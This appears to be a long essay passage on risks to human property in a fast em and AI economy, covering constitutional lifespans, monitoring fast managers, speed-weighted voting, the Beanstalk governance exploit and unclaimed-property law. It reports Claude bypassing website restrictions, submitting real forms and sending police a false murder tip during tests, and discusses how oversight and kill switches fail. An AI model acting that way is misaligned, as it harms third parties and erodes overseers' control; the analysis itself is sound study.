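Shares and inheritances have value only while a legal order protects them, and most written constitutions have been short-lived. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies 792 constitutions in independent countries since 1789. Half ended within 18 years, and only 19% lasted 50. The average was 32 years in Western Europe and about 12 in Latin America. Across all countries, it was 21 years up to the First World War and has been 12 since, although many of the later constitutions belong to newer and poorer states.

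A new constitution usually doesn't change who owns private property. French owners have held their houses under the Civil Code of 1804 through monarchies, empires and four republics. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions while its government remained authoritarian. So the 18-year half-life of a constitution is much shorter than the half-life of a title to a house.

Elkins and colleagues attribute the end of most constitutions to leaders who wanted more power than the rules allowed. In their account, a leader weighs what he would gain by breaking the constitution against the chance that others would stop him. If he goes ahead, he may amend the constitution to permit what he wants or replace it. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and issued another.

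A constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. But easy amendment may not help property owners, who need the clause that protects their property to survive. A government might amend that clause to save the rest of the constitution.

Old constitutions also seem less likely to be replaced than young ones. The 2007 study found that the risk of replacement peaked at around ages 10 and 35, and that constitutions did not begin to become entrenched until they were nearly 50. A later analysis, described in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), found a single peak at 15 followed by a steady decline. If age counts in subjective time, a property settlement at k = 1,000 would reach age 50 in about 18 calendar days, but at the historical rate four out of five would have failed by then.

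### States that grow old

*The vulnerability of aging states*, a paper by the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues, applies methods for studying human mortality to 324 premodern states from five millennia (described in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023). It finds that the risk of a state's ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for millennia. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, keeps doubling about every six or seven years.

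This rise partly supports Caplan's view that the risk to human property would grow as ems lost touch with the people who made the original settlement, but the levelling off is evidence against the risk growing indefinitely. If fast states aged in subjective time, the rise would last about ten calendar weeks at k = 1,000. However, the data concern the end of whole states, and nobody knows whether the risk to property followed the same curve.

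Timothy Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the study, thinks droughts and other disasters trigger a state's collapse only if it is already weak internally. According to an announcement from the University of Exeter, some societies survived their crises and lasted much longer, but only by reinventing themselves. Owners can lose a great deal in such changes. England's monasteries lost everything in the Reformation, even though the state survived. Conquest can be worse for them. Within twenty years of 1066, William the Conqueror had given most of the English nobility's land to his followers.

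### Governments that stop paying, and one loan that survived

A government can also break its promises while remaining in power. In *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?* (2007), the political scientist Michael Tomz and the economist Mark Wright studied defaults on private foreign lenders between 1820 and 2004 and found only a weak link between default and a poor economy. Some governments stopped paying when their economies were doing well, while others kept paying through severe slumps. Rapid growth in an em economy would therefore make human claims easier to pay but would not guarantee payment.

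Governments have tended to default on debts and seize companies at different times. Many defaults came in the 1930s and 1980s, whereas seizures of foreign companies, especially in oil and mining, were most common in the 1960s and 1970s. Owning both bonds and companies abroad would therefore have reduced an investor's chance of losing everything in one decade, although some loss over the century would have become more likely.

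A few loans have lasted for centuries. In 1648 a Dutch water board responsible for a dyke on the river Lek borrowed 1,000 guilders at 5% interest, with no repayment date. Its successor still pays the interest, and the bond has outlasted the Dutch Republic, French rule, the German occupation and the guilder itself. Yale University bought it as a historical document in 2003 for about €24,000.

In 1648 the interest was 50 guilders a year, roughly two months' wages for a skilled craftsman. It is now €11.35, less than an hour's pay at the Dutch minimum wage, because the board later halved the rate and inflation reduced the value of the payments. A family that had held the bond and spent the interest would have kept its legal right for 378 years but lost nearly all the real income from it. The small payment may have helped the bond survive, since a government short of money would gain little by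 cancelling it. An em borrower at k = 1,000 would match this record by paying interest for only four and a half calendar months.

### Owners as fast as their rivals

The table converts the half-lives to calendar time at k = 1,000. The last column instead assumes that the risk follows economic doublings and that the economy doubles every month.

| What might be lost | Half-life in ordinary years | If all risk follows subjective time | If all risk follows doublings |
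|---|---|---|---|
| A public company, counting mergers | 10 | 4 days | 3 weeks |
| A constitution | 18 | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| A public company, counting only bankruptcy and liquidation | 125 | 6 weeks | 8 months |
| A national stock market, if 7 of 28 were lost | 300 | 4 months | 20 months |
| A national stock market, if 2 of 23 were lost | 960 | 11 months | 5 years |

Company deaths probably belong mostly in the last column, since companies merge and fail as markets and technologies change. How long constitutions last seems to depend more on subjective time, because leaders can plot and persuade as fast as they think. But Elkins and colleagues suggest that some of the danger to constitutions may come when one political generation replaces another. If so, leaders with careers of a hundred subjective years might replace their constitutions less often than human leaders do.

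All of these rates come from a world where owners could think and act as fast as the people who threatened them. Some owners escaped with part of their wealth. In the late 1940s, many of Shanghai's cotton manufacturers moved money and machinery to Hong Kong before the Communists took the city. Russian investors had nearly eleven months between the tsar's abdication in March 1917 and the cancellation of the state's debts in February 1918. At k = 1,000, the same sequence of events would take about eight hours, and a human owner could sleep through it.

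Other owners have kept some of their wealth by bargaining. Lenders to a government that has defaulted often recover part of their money, because the government wants to borrow again and must first reach an agreement with them. Owners have also had votes, lawyers and friends in parliament, so leaders had reason to expect resistance if they broke the rules. If human owners needed a calendar month to organise, a leader at k = 1,000 would have 83 subjective years to replace the judges and spend the money.

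Historical rates therefore probably understate the danger to slow owners who have to defend themselves. They may overstate it for owners whose property is under the same laws as that of fast ems or AIs, because those ems or AIs could resist in time. Multiplying the whole rate by 1,000 would also overstate the danger, since some of the historical losses depended on wars, and armies would still move at ordinary speed. But the risk would be high even on the most favourable figures. If the loss of two markets in 23 is the right basis for the rate, and only a tenth of that risk scales with subjective time, owners would face a 7% chance of losing everything in the first calendar year, about a hundred times the risk today.

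## Monitoring property that is managed at machine speed

An owner has to notice a loss before she can resist it. This is hard even when she and her manager live at the same speed, because the manager sees the accounts every day and knows which losses were bad luck. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which an owner (the principal) depends on a manager (the agent) who knows more than she does and may want something different. Bursa's trustees exploited it when they borrowed cheaply from the endowments they managed, since a loan at the permitted rate looked proper in the accounts.

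Owners usually respond by inspecting the books, tying managers' pay to results and dismissing those who cheat. These measures work only if the owner finds out what the manager did while the manager still has something to lose. An em with a century-long career at k = 1,000 retires after about five calendar weeks. By the time quarterly accounts arrived, most of the ems responsible for them would have left.

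### A weekly report that covers 19 years

Suppose an em at k = 1,000 manages a retired woman's savings and sends her a report every Sunday. Each report covers 1,000 subjective weeks, or about 19 years. If the em makes 50 decisions of some importance in a subjective week, the woman has 50,000 to check. Checking them at a minute each would take her 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, and the em would make about a million more in that time. If she can spare an hour each Sunday, she can check 60 decisions, or 0.12%. With a manager at human speed, she could check all 50 of the week's decisions in 50 minutes.

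Random checks might still catch a manager who stole regularly. If one decision in 1,000 were a theft, and she could recognise it within the minute, she would have a 6% chance of finding one each week. On average, she would find one after about 17 weeks, by which time the thefts would have gone on for about 320 subjective years. A single large theft would be much safer for the manager, because she would have only a 0.12% chance of picking that decision out of 50,000.

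In practice she would read a summary, but two pages about 19 years would leave out almost everything, and a manager could hide something without writing a false sentence. She might hire a second em, or an AI, to go through the records and mark each decision as sound or suspicious, but then she would need a reason to trust that reviewer. She could test its work directly only by checking some of the decisions herself, and she can check only 60 a week. If the reviewer had marked all 60 correctly, she could be 95% confident that it had marked fewer than one in twenty of all the decisions wrongly, which still allows nearly 2,500 errors a week. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for tests in which its models had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One person reading a transcript a minute would have needed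 about 4,000 working years to read them all.

The woman's task is easier in one way, because a sensible investment plan might need few changes between Sundays. If the economy doubles every month, as Hanson expects, it grows by about 17% in a week, which is as much as today's economy grows in three and a half years. What the manager chooses to do in 19 years is a greater risk to her than market changes making the plan outdated.

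### Owners in name

Because of this gap in knowledge, Millidge doubts that ownership would bring control. He argues that shareholders' power today mostly limits the worst abuses, and that companies AI agents founded and ran would be even harder to restrain, partly because the agents could probably coordinate with each other better than human managers do.

He compares human owners to landlords in the Industrial Revolution. A landlord who let fields to farmers could judge his tenants fairly well because yields were stable and roughly known to everyone. When a tenant wanted to build a factory, the landlord had no idea what the site would earn, and the tenant kept much of the gain. Human shareholders could be in the same position while keeping all their current formal powers, much as some monarchs still appoint governments that other people have chosen.

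Even a shareholder who wants only good dividends, and doesn't care who makes the decisions, needs information to tell whether the dividends are good. If a fund returns 50% in a month when it could have returned 100%, its owner may be delighted without knowing that the manager has taken a quarter of what her money could have become.

### Checking as the scarce resource

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this shortage of checking. They compare two costs. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computers improve and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on human time and experience and on how long the consequences take to appear. Agents can therefore take on new tasks faster than people can afford to check them. The model sorts work into four zones:

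| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The first popular AI products generated chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which customers could judge in seconds. Managing somebody's savings for thirty years belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone, because the owner may learn only at the end whether the manager did it well. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use unverified agents anyway, because the firm keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk. They call the result "counterfeit utility", output that scores well on every measure but doesn't give people what they wanted. For example, a rentier's account could show a rising balance but be unable to pay out.

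Catalini and colleagues also expect people to become worse at checking. Accountants learn to recognise bad accounts by preparing ordinary ones for years, and if AI does the junior work, fewer people will gain that experience. They warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when the two share blind spots. If two independent checkers each miss 10% of bad decisions, only 1% get past both, but if the second checker is a copy of the first, 10% still do.

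The model is theoretical, and verification isn't always so hard. A computer can quickly confirm a mathematical proof that took months to find. An owner can also test whether her money exists by withdrawing some of it. But this test is least reliable against fraud, which she most needs to catch, because a fraudster can pay small withdrawals out of other clients' deposits.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand them, notice when something is wrong, override them and stop them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call these requirements naive about agents because they assume that a person can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. An automatic kill switch needs a list of the events that should trigger it, and an agent in a new situation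 may do something nobody listed. An action can be undone only if there is a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one once the agent has spent the money. If a human overseer took ten seconds to notice a problem and press a button, an em at k = 1,000 would have nearly three subjective hours before the button was pressed.

The Act is also weaker in practice than Article 14 makes it sound. Developers must make oversight possible, but the firms that use the systems have only a minimal duty to carry it out. Close supervision is expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent that works alone. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and many agents may never count as high-risk.

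Gardhouse and colleagues begin with a much smaller piece of property, an office vending machine that Anthropic let Claude run. The business lost money within a month, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost. Results improved considerably when a newer version had a second AI as its "CEO". Even with this supervisor, the same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. Anyone could discover these failures by counting the stock and the cash, but the owner of a large portfolio can't check it that way.

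### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Stock markets have shown what happens when programs act faster than the people responsible for them. On 6 May 2010, one trader's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It sold about 35,000, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to official findings quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a journal article. Other traders bought the falling futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

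FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the E-Mini lost 5% within four and a half minutes. Offers to buy it shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price stabilised. Investors traded about $56 billion of shares between 2:40 and 3:00, and the exchanges cancelled the worst of those trades after the market closed. Regulators published a preliminary explanation on 18 May but took until 30 September to publish the final one, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

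Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had no such automatic stop on the system that sent its orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes how a technician copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, an old program on the eighth server, unused since 2003, began sending orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight bought and sold 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. It was left with $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million.

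Knight's staff had several chances to stop the error sooner. An internal system sent 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing at the start of trading, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display each account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempted repair, engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started the old program on those as well, and the error continued until Knight stopped sending orders.

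Both events were very conspicuous accidents. A manager who wanted to rob Knight would have avoided moving the price of 37 stocks by more than 10% in one morning. Fast trading was dangerous for Knight because the people who had to correct it were slow. Engineers at k = 1,000 would have had a subjective month to find the fault, which could have saved the firm.

### A false tip from Claude

A small error can go unnoticed for much longer. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) adds that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly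 chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October.

Those 81 days include the time Anthropic took both to find the incident and to report it, so they don't show how quickly a determined investigator could have found it. But Anthropic had built the model and was running the task itself. A retired shareholder would know far less about what her manager's agents were doing.

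| Interval | Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange's automatic pause in the Flash Crash | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| The E-Mini's steepest fall | 4.5 minutes | 3 days |
| Knight's error | 45 minutes | 1 month |
| Claude's false tip to Anthropic's notice to the police | 81 days | 220 years |
| The Flash Crash to the final official explanation | 147 days | 400 years |
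| Knight's error to its penalty | 14½ months | 1,200 years |

### Why shareholders can usually afford not to watch

One reason for optimism is that shareholders already own companies they can't monitor themselves. A pensioner with a global fund owns parts of thousands of companies and reads none of their accounts, yet she usually gets her dividends because other people watch the companies for her. Auditors check the books, courts punish fraud, rivals take over badly run firms, and traders sell shares when they discover bad news. How far she could rely on them in a fast economy depends on whether they could speed up too, and whether they would still be working for her.

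Human auditors would face the same 50,000 decisions a week as the owner. Fast auditors could keep up, but she would have to trust them as she trusts a summariser. Knight's compliance staff concluded in 2011 that its controls met the SEC's rule, and its chief executive signed the yearly certificate less than five months before the disaster. The reviewers had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order system itself went wrong. Regulators struggle to hire people who could ask such questions. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office offers senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay $241,000 to $422,000 in their European offices.

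Courts and regulators are slower still. The SEC (2013) announced Knight's $12 million penalty more than fourteen months after the error. Such a penalty can deter a company that expects to be there to pay it. It would hardly worry an em manager at k = 1,000, because about twelve successors could have held the job before the regulator acted.

Rivals could speed up more easily. Knight merged with a competitor, Getco, eleven months after its losses, but fast rivals might make an offer within minutes. However, a bidder has to buy the shares from their owners, who may need weeks to answer. Competition also punishes waste more reliably than theft from shareholders, since a company can attract customers with low prices while its managers keep the profits.

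Share prices are the most promising of these supports. A price reflects what many traders know, and traders who misjudge it lose money. Fast traders could correct prices at machine speed, and a slow owner of the same shares would benefit without doing anything. If managers cheated all shareholders alike, the price would fall and the company would find it harder to raise money. Prices can be badly wrong for a few minutes, as they were in the 2010 flash crash, but shareholders who didn't trade that afternoon avoided selling at the lowest prices.

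This protection depends on her shares carrying the same rights as the fast traders' shares. Suppose a company required every shareholder to confirm their holding within an hour or lose it. Fast traders would have six subjective weeks to comply, but the woman who reads her report on Sundays would lose all her shares. The share price might even rise, because the company would be divided among fewer owners. If she lived on a pension or a trust instead of shares, there might be no market price to watch.

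## Voting and changes in the law

Suppose a legislature of ems running at 1,000 times human speed (k = 1,000) considers a 60% tax on the wealth of anyone who doesn't work. A member introduces the bill at nine in the morning, and the legislature passes it at five in the afternoon. In between, the ems have eleven subjective months to hold hearings, commission studies and argue over amendments. The tax office collects the money overnight. Nobody has broken a law, and no em would think the process hasty. But a human owner who missed the news that day might not hear of the tax until after it had been collected.

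How exposed a human property owner is to changes in the law depends on who sets the agenda, how much notice voters get, how much each vote counts, and how soon a decision takes effect.

### Agenda, notice and effect

Whoever controls the agenda can choose when to hold a vote and try again after losing. This happened in 2024 at Compound, an online lending program whose users govern it by voting with digital tokens. A large token holder made a proposal that other users regarded as an attack. According to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), voters rejected it by 710,978 votes to 95,865, rejected a second version by 578,664 to 118,530, and passed a third by 682,191 to 633,636. Some opponents may have stayed away because voting cost them money and their side seemed to be winning.

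A property right survives only if its defenders win every vote. If a proposal to remove it had a 1% chance of passing each time and its supporters tried once per subjective year, it would have about even odds of passing within 69 attempts, which would take about 25 calendar days at k = 1,000. Voters who had refused many times might become harder to persuade, but slow voters might also stop turning up.

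Two weeks' notice of a vote would give human owners time to read a bill and organise. Ems running 1,000 times faster than humans (k = 1,000) would wait 38 subjective years, even to vote on repairing their own cooling pipes. They would have a legitimate reason to count notice in subjective time, but two subjective weeks last only 20 calendar minutes, too short for human owners to prepare.

Elections raise the same difficulty. A four-year term lasts 4,000 subjective years for ems, so only about one in forty ems with a century-long career would be working on an election day. If ems voted every four subjective years instead, they would hold an election every 35 hours, or about 250 a year. A human who slept for eight hours would miss nearly a quarter of a term.

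The date a decision takes effect determines whether losing a vote is final. If the tax in the example began a calendar year after the vote, owners would have that year to campaign for its repeal. Once the tax office had collected and spent the money, repeal would come too late.

### Votes weighted by speed

Hanson expects that em democracies would probably weight votes by speed. He thinks one vote per em would work badly, and one reason may be that a party could multiply its votes by slowing its members down and copying them. A computer that runs one em at k = 1,000 could instead run about a thousand at human speed, turning one vote into about a thousand. Weighting votes by speed would remove this advantage, because the fast em and the thousand slow ones would have the same voting power.

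The table shows what different rules would do in a state with a million people and a million ems at k = 1,000, where all the ems are copies of the same thousand people.

| Voting rule | People's votes | Ems' votes | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 1 million | 1 million | 50% |
| One vote each, after ems use their hardware to run slow copies | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| Votes weighted by speed | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.1% |
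| All copies of one person share one vote | 1 million | 1,000 | 99.9% |

With 0.1% of the votes, people could decide only the closest contests. A rule of one vote each would protect people only if the state also limited the copying of AIs. Bostrom and Shulman reach the same conclusion about digital minds in general. They argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy has to either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

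The rule in the last row comes from *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of em democracy. One participant suggested dividing a person's voting power whenever that person makes a copy, so the total never grows. This would leave people in charge, but each em in the example would have a thousandth of a vote.

The case for weighting votes by speed is that a law affects a fast mind for more subjective time per calendar year. As another participant noted, a politician's four-year term lasts 40 subjective years for an em at ten times human speed. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that subjective time is the correct measure of how much well-being someone gains from a longer life. They were not writing about votes, but the reasoning applies to them too. If a bad law makes every day slightly worse, an em at 1,000 times human speed lives through a thousand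 years of such days for each year a human does.

However, this exaggerates each em's stake. Over a career of one or two subjective centuries, an em would live under the law for about three to seven times as long as a human would in a thirty-year retirement, not a thousand times. Most of the extra weight would belong to ems who don't exist yet, and today's ems might not vote as they would. A tax that took everything a retired human had would also ruin the only life that person has, however many subjective years other voters lived through.

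Another objection to weighting votes by speed is that ems who can buy speed could buy votes, and an employer who pays for its workers' hardware could decide how many votes they have. A participant in the discussion replied that the rich probably have cheaper ways to buy influence. Even so, speed-weighting would make buying votes a routine part of renting computers.

The rule would also be hard to administer. Hanson concedes that it needs intrusive monitoring, since officials would have to know how fast every em was running, and an em might speed up just for polling day. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a mind that is one individual on Monday, a thousand on Tuesday and one again on Wednesday, and raises the question of how many votes it should get, which would presumably depend on the day of the election.

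Human owners would do better at shareholders' meetings, where voting power depends on shares rather than speed. But even a majority shareholder can lose a vote she doesn't know about.

### The Beanstalk takeover

Hanson also suggests that ems might allow people to sell their votes. In April 2022, Beanstalk, a program that issued a digital coin meant to be worth one dollar, was taken over when voting power changed hands faster than other voters could respond. Its users voted on changes to the program, and their voting power depended on what they had deposited. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) explains that an emergency rule let a proposal take effect after 24 hours if about two-thirds of the votes supported it.

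On Sunday 17 April, after the 24 hours had passed, an attacker used borrowed money to briefly gain about 80% of the votes. In a single transaction, the attacker passed a proposal and used it to transfer Beanstalk's assets to their own account. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on organisations of this kind, puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that the developers offered the attacker $1.8 million for returning 90% of the stolen funds.

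Ordinary holders had a day to examine the proposal but no warning of the majority that would pass it. Even if all of them had voted against it, they would have had only about 20% of the votes. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, reports that they learned of the attack immediately and shut off voting, but the money was already gone. They called it theft, and a court might well agree. But the program's rules had allowed the transfer, and no judge or official had to approve it first.

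The attack needed fast transactions rather than fast thought, so it doesn't show what minds at k = 1,000 would do. But it shows that notice gives little protection if voting power can change at the last moment. According to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), ten of 28 attacks in one study relied on buying large numbers of votes that counted immediately.

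Beanstalk's *Governance Proposals (June 2023)* (2023) sets out the rules its users later adopted. A two-thirds majority can still pass a proposal after 24 hours, but only votes that holders had when voting opened now count, and a group of signers has to carry out the decision. According to Beanstalk's technical description, this takes five of nine signers, and the 24-hour minimum balances users' need for time to consider a proposal against the possible need for emergency repairs to the program. After their own dispute, Compound's users added a similar check, a power to cancel proposals that had passed but not yet taken effect.

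Beanstalk's rules also differ in how they treat people who don't vote. A change to the program needs more than half of all votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. Small grants from one of its funds go through automatically unless holders of at least 10% of the votes take part. Slow owners with a large share of the votes would therefore be fairly safe if they slept through a vote on a program change, but they could lose money if they slept through one on a grant.

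A majority decision doesn't have to hurt people who miss the vote. The survey of attacks describes how the members of another organisation, DigixDAO, voted to dissolve it and return its treasury to all token holders, so even holders who never heard of the vote had a claim to their share.

Some organisations give more weight to votes whose holders agree not to sell their tokens for a long time. Counting that time in calendar years would strongly favour human owners, because an em at k = 1,000 that committed for one calendar year would give up the right to sell for ten careers. Ems would have as much reason to call this rule unfair as humans would have to object to speed-weighting.

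### Laws that people cannot follow

Winning votes would help human owners less if they could no longer tell what the law was. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents will increasingly draft, interpret and enforce the law. In 2023, a Brazilian city used AI to write a law about water meters, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to use AI for national legislation. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions.

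Kolt describes several ways this could undermine the rule of law. New rules might appear so quickly that people couldn't know what the law was on a given day. Judgments might rest on reasoning that no human could understand. A law might require precautions against more risks than a person could think of, so a human landlord would break it however careful she was. Rules that adapted to each case in real time would not be general or public, and Kolt argues that they would amount to arbitrary power rather than law.

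Even careful lawmakers could make the law unstable for humans. At a speedup of k = 1,000, a rule that ems changed only once a subjective century would change every five calendar weeks. If their legislature passed 50 laws per subjective year, humans would face 137 new laws a day.

Enforcement by AI agents could make this worse. Officials today miss or ignore many small offences because they have limited time. AI agents might detect all of them, so an owner could pay a penalty for every obscure rule she broke without having read it. Kolt adds that people who wanted to challenge a law might face penalties before a court could hear them.

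These arguments are about what could happen. Today, AI can write a bill in seconds, but a human council or parliament still has to pass it. Kolt also notes that AI might make the law more consistent, which would benefit owners if they could find out what the law required of them.

### Entrenched rights

One reply is that a constitution could protect human property from ordinary majorities. It might forbid taking human property without full compensation and require the consent of human owners to change that clause. Speed-weighted votes in the legislature would then matter much less.

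But the clause works only if judges refuse to apply laws that break it. If em judges served for thirty subjective years each, about 33 of them would hold each court seat in a single calendar year. They would all have to interpret "full compensation" in much the same way, and officials would have to obey their rulings when the government wanted the money. Half of all national constitutions since 1789 ended within 18 years, even though their judges and citizens lived at the same speed.

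AI judges might be steadier, since a model can stay unchanged for a year. Kolt worries that the same few underlying models could both draft laws and judge cases. If a court shared the legislature's blind spots, it would be less likely to catch the legislature's mistakes.

Owners might prefer a program that blocked any transfer without their consent. Such a program couldn't reinterpret the clause, but it would also carry out a transfer that its authors never meant to allow, as happened to Beanstalk's users. Someone would need the power to stop or repair it, and the owners' security would then depend on that person.

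### Keeping the vote for humans

People could instead refuse to give ems or AIs any votes. This would settle the problems that copying and speed cause for voting, but human legislators would still depend on fast officials to carry out their decisions. *Rapid fire governance*, a personal essay about the United States, proposes that Congress should be able to inspect everything the executive's AI agents do and quickly cut off payments for their computing. It warns that a month's delay could be equivalent to years. At k = 1,000, a month would be equivalent to 83 years. Even a fast vote to cut off payments would work only if the people or machines running the data centres obeyed Congress rather than the agents.

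There is also a moral objection. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, a hypothetical AI with a mind much like an adult human's. She has to live under laws and social rules but can't vote, own property or express political views, so she appears to suffer a wrongful loss of political rights. If ems are people in every way that matters, the objection is very strong. It is also a practical problem, because the ems enforcing the arrangement might think it unjust. The objection would not apply to an AI agent with no interests of its own.

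In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse see a case for a narrower set of rights that would let digital people own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. They also warn that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Ems who owned property but couldn't vote would have a reason to defend property law, and they could spend their money on influencing human voters.

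Alternatively, people could share the vote with digital minds and limit how many new ones anyone may create. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to govern what happens on any hardware that could run digital minds, including privately owned computers. Human inspectors couldn't keep up with copies that appeared and vanished within minutes, so fast AI inspectors would have to do most of the inspecting. Human voters would then rely on those inspectors to report illegal copies, even copies that would vote the way the inspectors wanted.

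## Lawsuits, deadlines and the renegotiation of contracts

A human owner can lose property by missing a deadline even if nobody changes the law. Legal systems limit the time for defending a right, and someone who misses the deadline can lose to an opponent with a weaker claim. Today both sides experience time at the same speed, so a reasonably attentive owner can usually meet these deadlines.

### Rights that lapse

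A limitation period is the time someone has to start a lawsuit. In England it is generally six years for breach of contract. Lawmakers set such limits because witnesses forget and papers go missing, and because people need to know eventually that nobody will sue them over an old deal.

Under adverse possession, someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. The rule settles old boundary disputes and favours people who use land over owners who have forgotten it. In England, an occupier of registered land can apply for ownership after ten years. The Land Registry then writes to the registered owner, who can usually block the application by objecting within 65 working days. The owner then has two more years to remove the occupier.

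A court gives a default judgment against a defendant who doesn't respond. Without this rule, anyone could stop a lawsuit by ignoring it. Defendants in US federal courts normally have 21 days to answer. A judge can cancel a default judgment if the defendant had a good excuse and asks in time.

US states also take over bank accounts, shares and other assets whose owners have been out of contact for several years, a process called escheat. In *Azure Ltd. v. I-Flow*, the California Supreme Court said that California's law is meant to find the owners and return their property, and to let the state, rather than the bank or company holding the property, use it until they appear.

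### Jan Peters's Amazon shares

Jan Peters, a German programmer, worked for Amazon in Munich from 2000 to 2010 and left with 1,029 shares, which he meant to keep until he retired. California treats an account as abandoned if its owner neither uses it nor contacts the broker for three years. His broker, Charles Schwab, handed the shares to the state, which sold them in 2018 for $1.6 million. According to Comstock's, a Californian magazine, Peters found out in 2020, after companies began emailing him offers to recover his lost stock for a fee. By 2025 the shares would have been worth about $4.2 million.

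California paid him the $1.6 million, and he sued for the rest. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him in *Peters v. Cohen* (2025). The judges reasoned that the state had not taken his property because it had held the money in trust for him. They also concluded that the Eleventh Amendment, which restricts lawsuits against states in federal courts, prevented them from awarding him the later gain.

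In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), his lawyers Palmer, Massey and Vallacher accuse officials of changing his address to "Munich, CA 00000" and posting the legal notice there. The trial judge treated this as a disputed fact and decided the case on other grounds.

WHYY's *States, including Delaware, go after unclaimed property, use it to patch budgets* reports that Delaware sold two researchers' shares for $1.7 million in 2009 without contacting them. The same shares were worth $13.7 million in a 2014 takeover.

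The best-known challenge to California's unclaimed property law began when an owner lost 52,000 Intel shares after going three years without cashing a dividend cheque or contacting the company. The state's list of people it couldn't find had included Angelina Jolie and Kobe Bryant. ABA Journal's *Ads Not Enough to Warn of Unclaimed Property* reports that the Ninth Circuit ordered an injunction requiring California to change how it notified owners. California amended its law in 2007, and the Ninth Circuit accepted the new procedure.

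The owners then asked the US Supreme Court whether the new notices met constitutional standards. On 29 February 2016 the Court declined to hear the case, *Taylor v. Yee*, which left the lower court's decision in place without endorsing it. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the refusal because the case had a "convoluted history", but wrote separately to criticise the states. Several had cut their waiting periods, some from as long as fifteen years to three, and some still relied on methods such as newspaper notices. He observed that technology was making owners easier to find, while many states seemed to be doing less to find them. He thought the question might deserve review in a future case. The Court turned down another petition about California's notices in December 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hashim v. Cohen* (2023).

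States have a financial reason to keep waiting periods short. Unclaimed property supplies about 12% of Delaware's budget, according to the public radio station KAZU. California returned 39% of the money it received in 2019–20, but has averaged 30% in more recent years.

Ohio has gone further with a new law that permanently transfers old unclaimed funds to the state, partly to pay for a football stadium, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Another law firm, Alston & Bird (2025), says owners can still claim their funds until 2036 but sees a strong case that the law takes private property unconstitutionally. WYSO's *Another ruling blocks Ohio's transfer of unclaimed money for sports facilities fund* (2026) reports that a magistrate ordered a halt to the transfer of a billion dollars.

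Peters eventually got the sale price. In Hanson's economy, where savings can double every month, that remedy would be nearly worthless. Savings would grow as much in six weeks as Peters's shares did in about seven years. An owner who recovered the sale price a year late would get about 1/4,096 of what her investment could have become.

### Resetting the deadlines

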